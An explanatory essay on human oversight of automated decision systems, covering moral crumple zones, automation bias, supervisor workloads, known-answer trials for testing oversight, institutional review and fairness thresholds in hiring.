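A supervisor who can't prevent a failure may still be held responsible for it. The European Group on Ethics raised this concern in 2018 when it asked about moral "crumple zones".

For example, a benefits officer might have to confirm 300 decisions in a seven-hour day, which allows 84 seconds for each. If reading a file properly takes four minutes, the officer can properly read only 105 of them. When a family wrongly loses its income, the officer is on record as having confirmed the decision, and the manager who set the target and the company that built the system appear to have had a human safeguard in place.

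Supervisors are to blame for some failures, and holding them accountable may make them more careful. An officer who had an hour to review a file and didn't open it should be held responsible. A fair investigation would give the same case to several trained colleagues under the same conditions. If most of them also miss the error, the fault lies mainly with whoever set those conditions.

### Improving the supervisor's conditions

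Defenders of human oversight can accept much of this criticism and argue that organisations have mostly implemented oversight badly. Organisations can improve supervisors' screens, training and workloads.

Developers often add explanations or confidence levels to help people judge an AI system's output, but Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither made a significant difference on average. Changing what the supervisor does is more promising. The software could withhold the system's recommendation until the person has recorded a view, or show evidence that the system didn't use. The task could also be divided so that the system does only the parts it is clearly better at. Only three of the 106 experiments in their review involved this kind of division, and the average gain was small and could be due to chance.

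Laux and Ruschemeier describe measures that American researchers have proposed to reduce racial and gender bias in courts. These include on-screen reminders that people are fallible, a slower pace and simpler tasks. They may not work as well against automation bias, which has more to do with attention than with prejudice.

Training probably helps most when it is specific. The professionals the Joint Research Centre interviewed wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. A recruiter told only to "use your judgement" will fall back on intuition, but may improve if told that the tool misreads two-column CVs and, each month, which overrides were mistaken.

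To limit workload, the benefits office could cap each officer at 105 files a day, but it would then need nearly three times as many officers. It might instead send them only the doubtful cases, if the system can identify these reliably. More time per file won't help if a decision takes effect before the officer sees it, as happened with some payments in the ten-minute veto window.

### Testing oversight before use

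An organisation can also test the supervisor and the system together before it relies on either. The simplest trial uses cases with known answers, including some that the AI system gets wrong. The organisation then compares the results of the system alone, the staff alone and the two together. Most of the studies above used such comparisons, and a hospital or welfare office can do the same.

The trial has to be larger than many organisations would expect. Suppose the supervisor in the first example reviews 1,000 outputs in a trial, correcting 30 errors and adding 38. Chance alone could easily produce that net increase of 8 errors. If the supervisor's judgements are independent, the 95% margin of error is about 14, so the true effect might be anything from 22 extra errors to 6 fewer. With 4,000 outputs and the same rates, the net increase would be 32 errors with a margin of about 27, which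 is just enough to conclude that the review does harm.

A trial with more wrong outputs than usual could save time, but it would overstate how well supervisors catch errors, because people who see an error in every fifth case stay more alert than people who see one in every fiftieth. A trial also measures supervisors while they know they are being watched. It is safer to continue testing after launch by inserting a few known errors into normal work, provided that the software intercepts them before they affect anyone.

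### Review by the institution

Green would go further and shift the burden to the institution. A public agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works; appointing a supervisor would not be enough. The public would then have to review and approve that justification before the agency could adopt the system.

This directly answers the charge of false reassurance, but a town of 20,000 people can't run a trial with 4,000 cases for every tool it buys. It could rely on tests from a larger city that uses the same tool, though the results may not apply if the town's staff have less time or training.

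The Joint Research Centre also recommends moving from individual oversight to a wider system. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends continuously monitoring what people and AI decide together, and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Gaudeul and colleagues also recommend reviewing the overrides. In their experiment, checking only the fair system would have shown that it did not use gender or nationality, but would have missed the preferences that the professionals brought to the final choice.

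Monitoring of this kind still needs a standard of fairness. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring tool whose provider treats selection as suspect if one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. If an employer invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the threshold, but inviting one more woman would make the rates equal. A supervisor might reasonably call the process fair despite the figures. EU discrimination law doesn't bind the employer to the provider's threshold, and has relied more on context than on fixed percentages. With 1,000 women and 1,000 men, the same rates would mean inviting 300 women and 400 men. Chance could hardly explain that gap, and the employer would have to look for the cause in both the tool and the recruiters.
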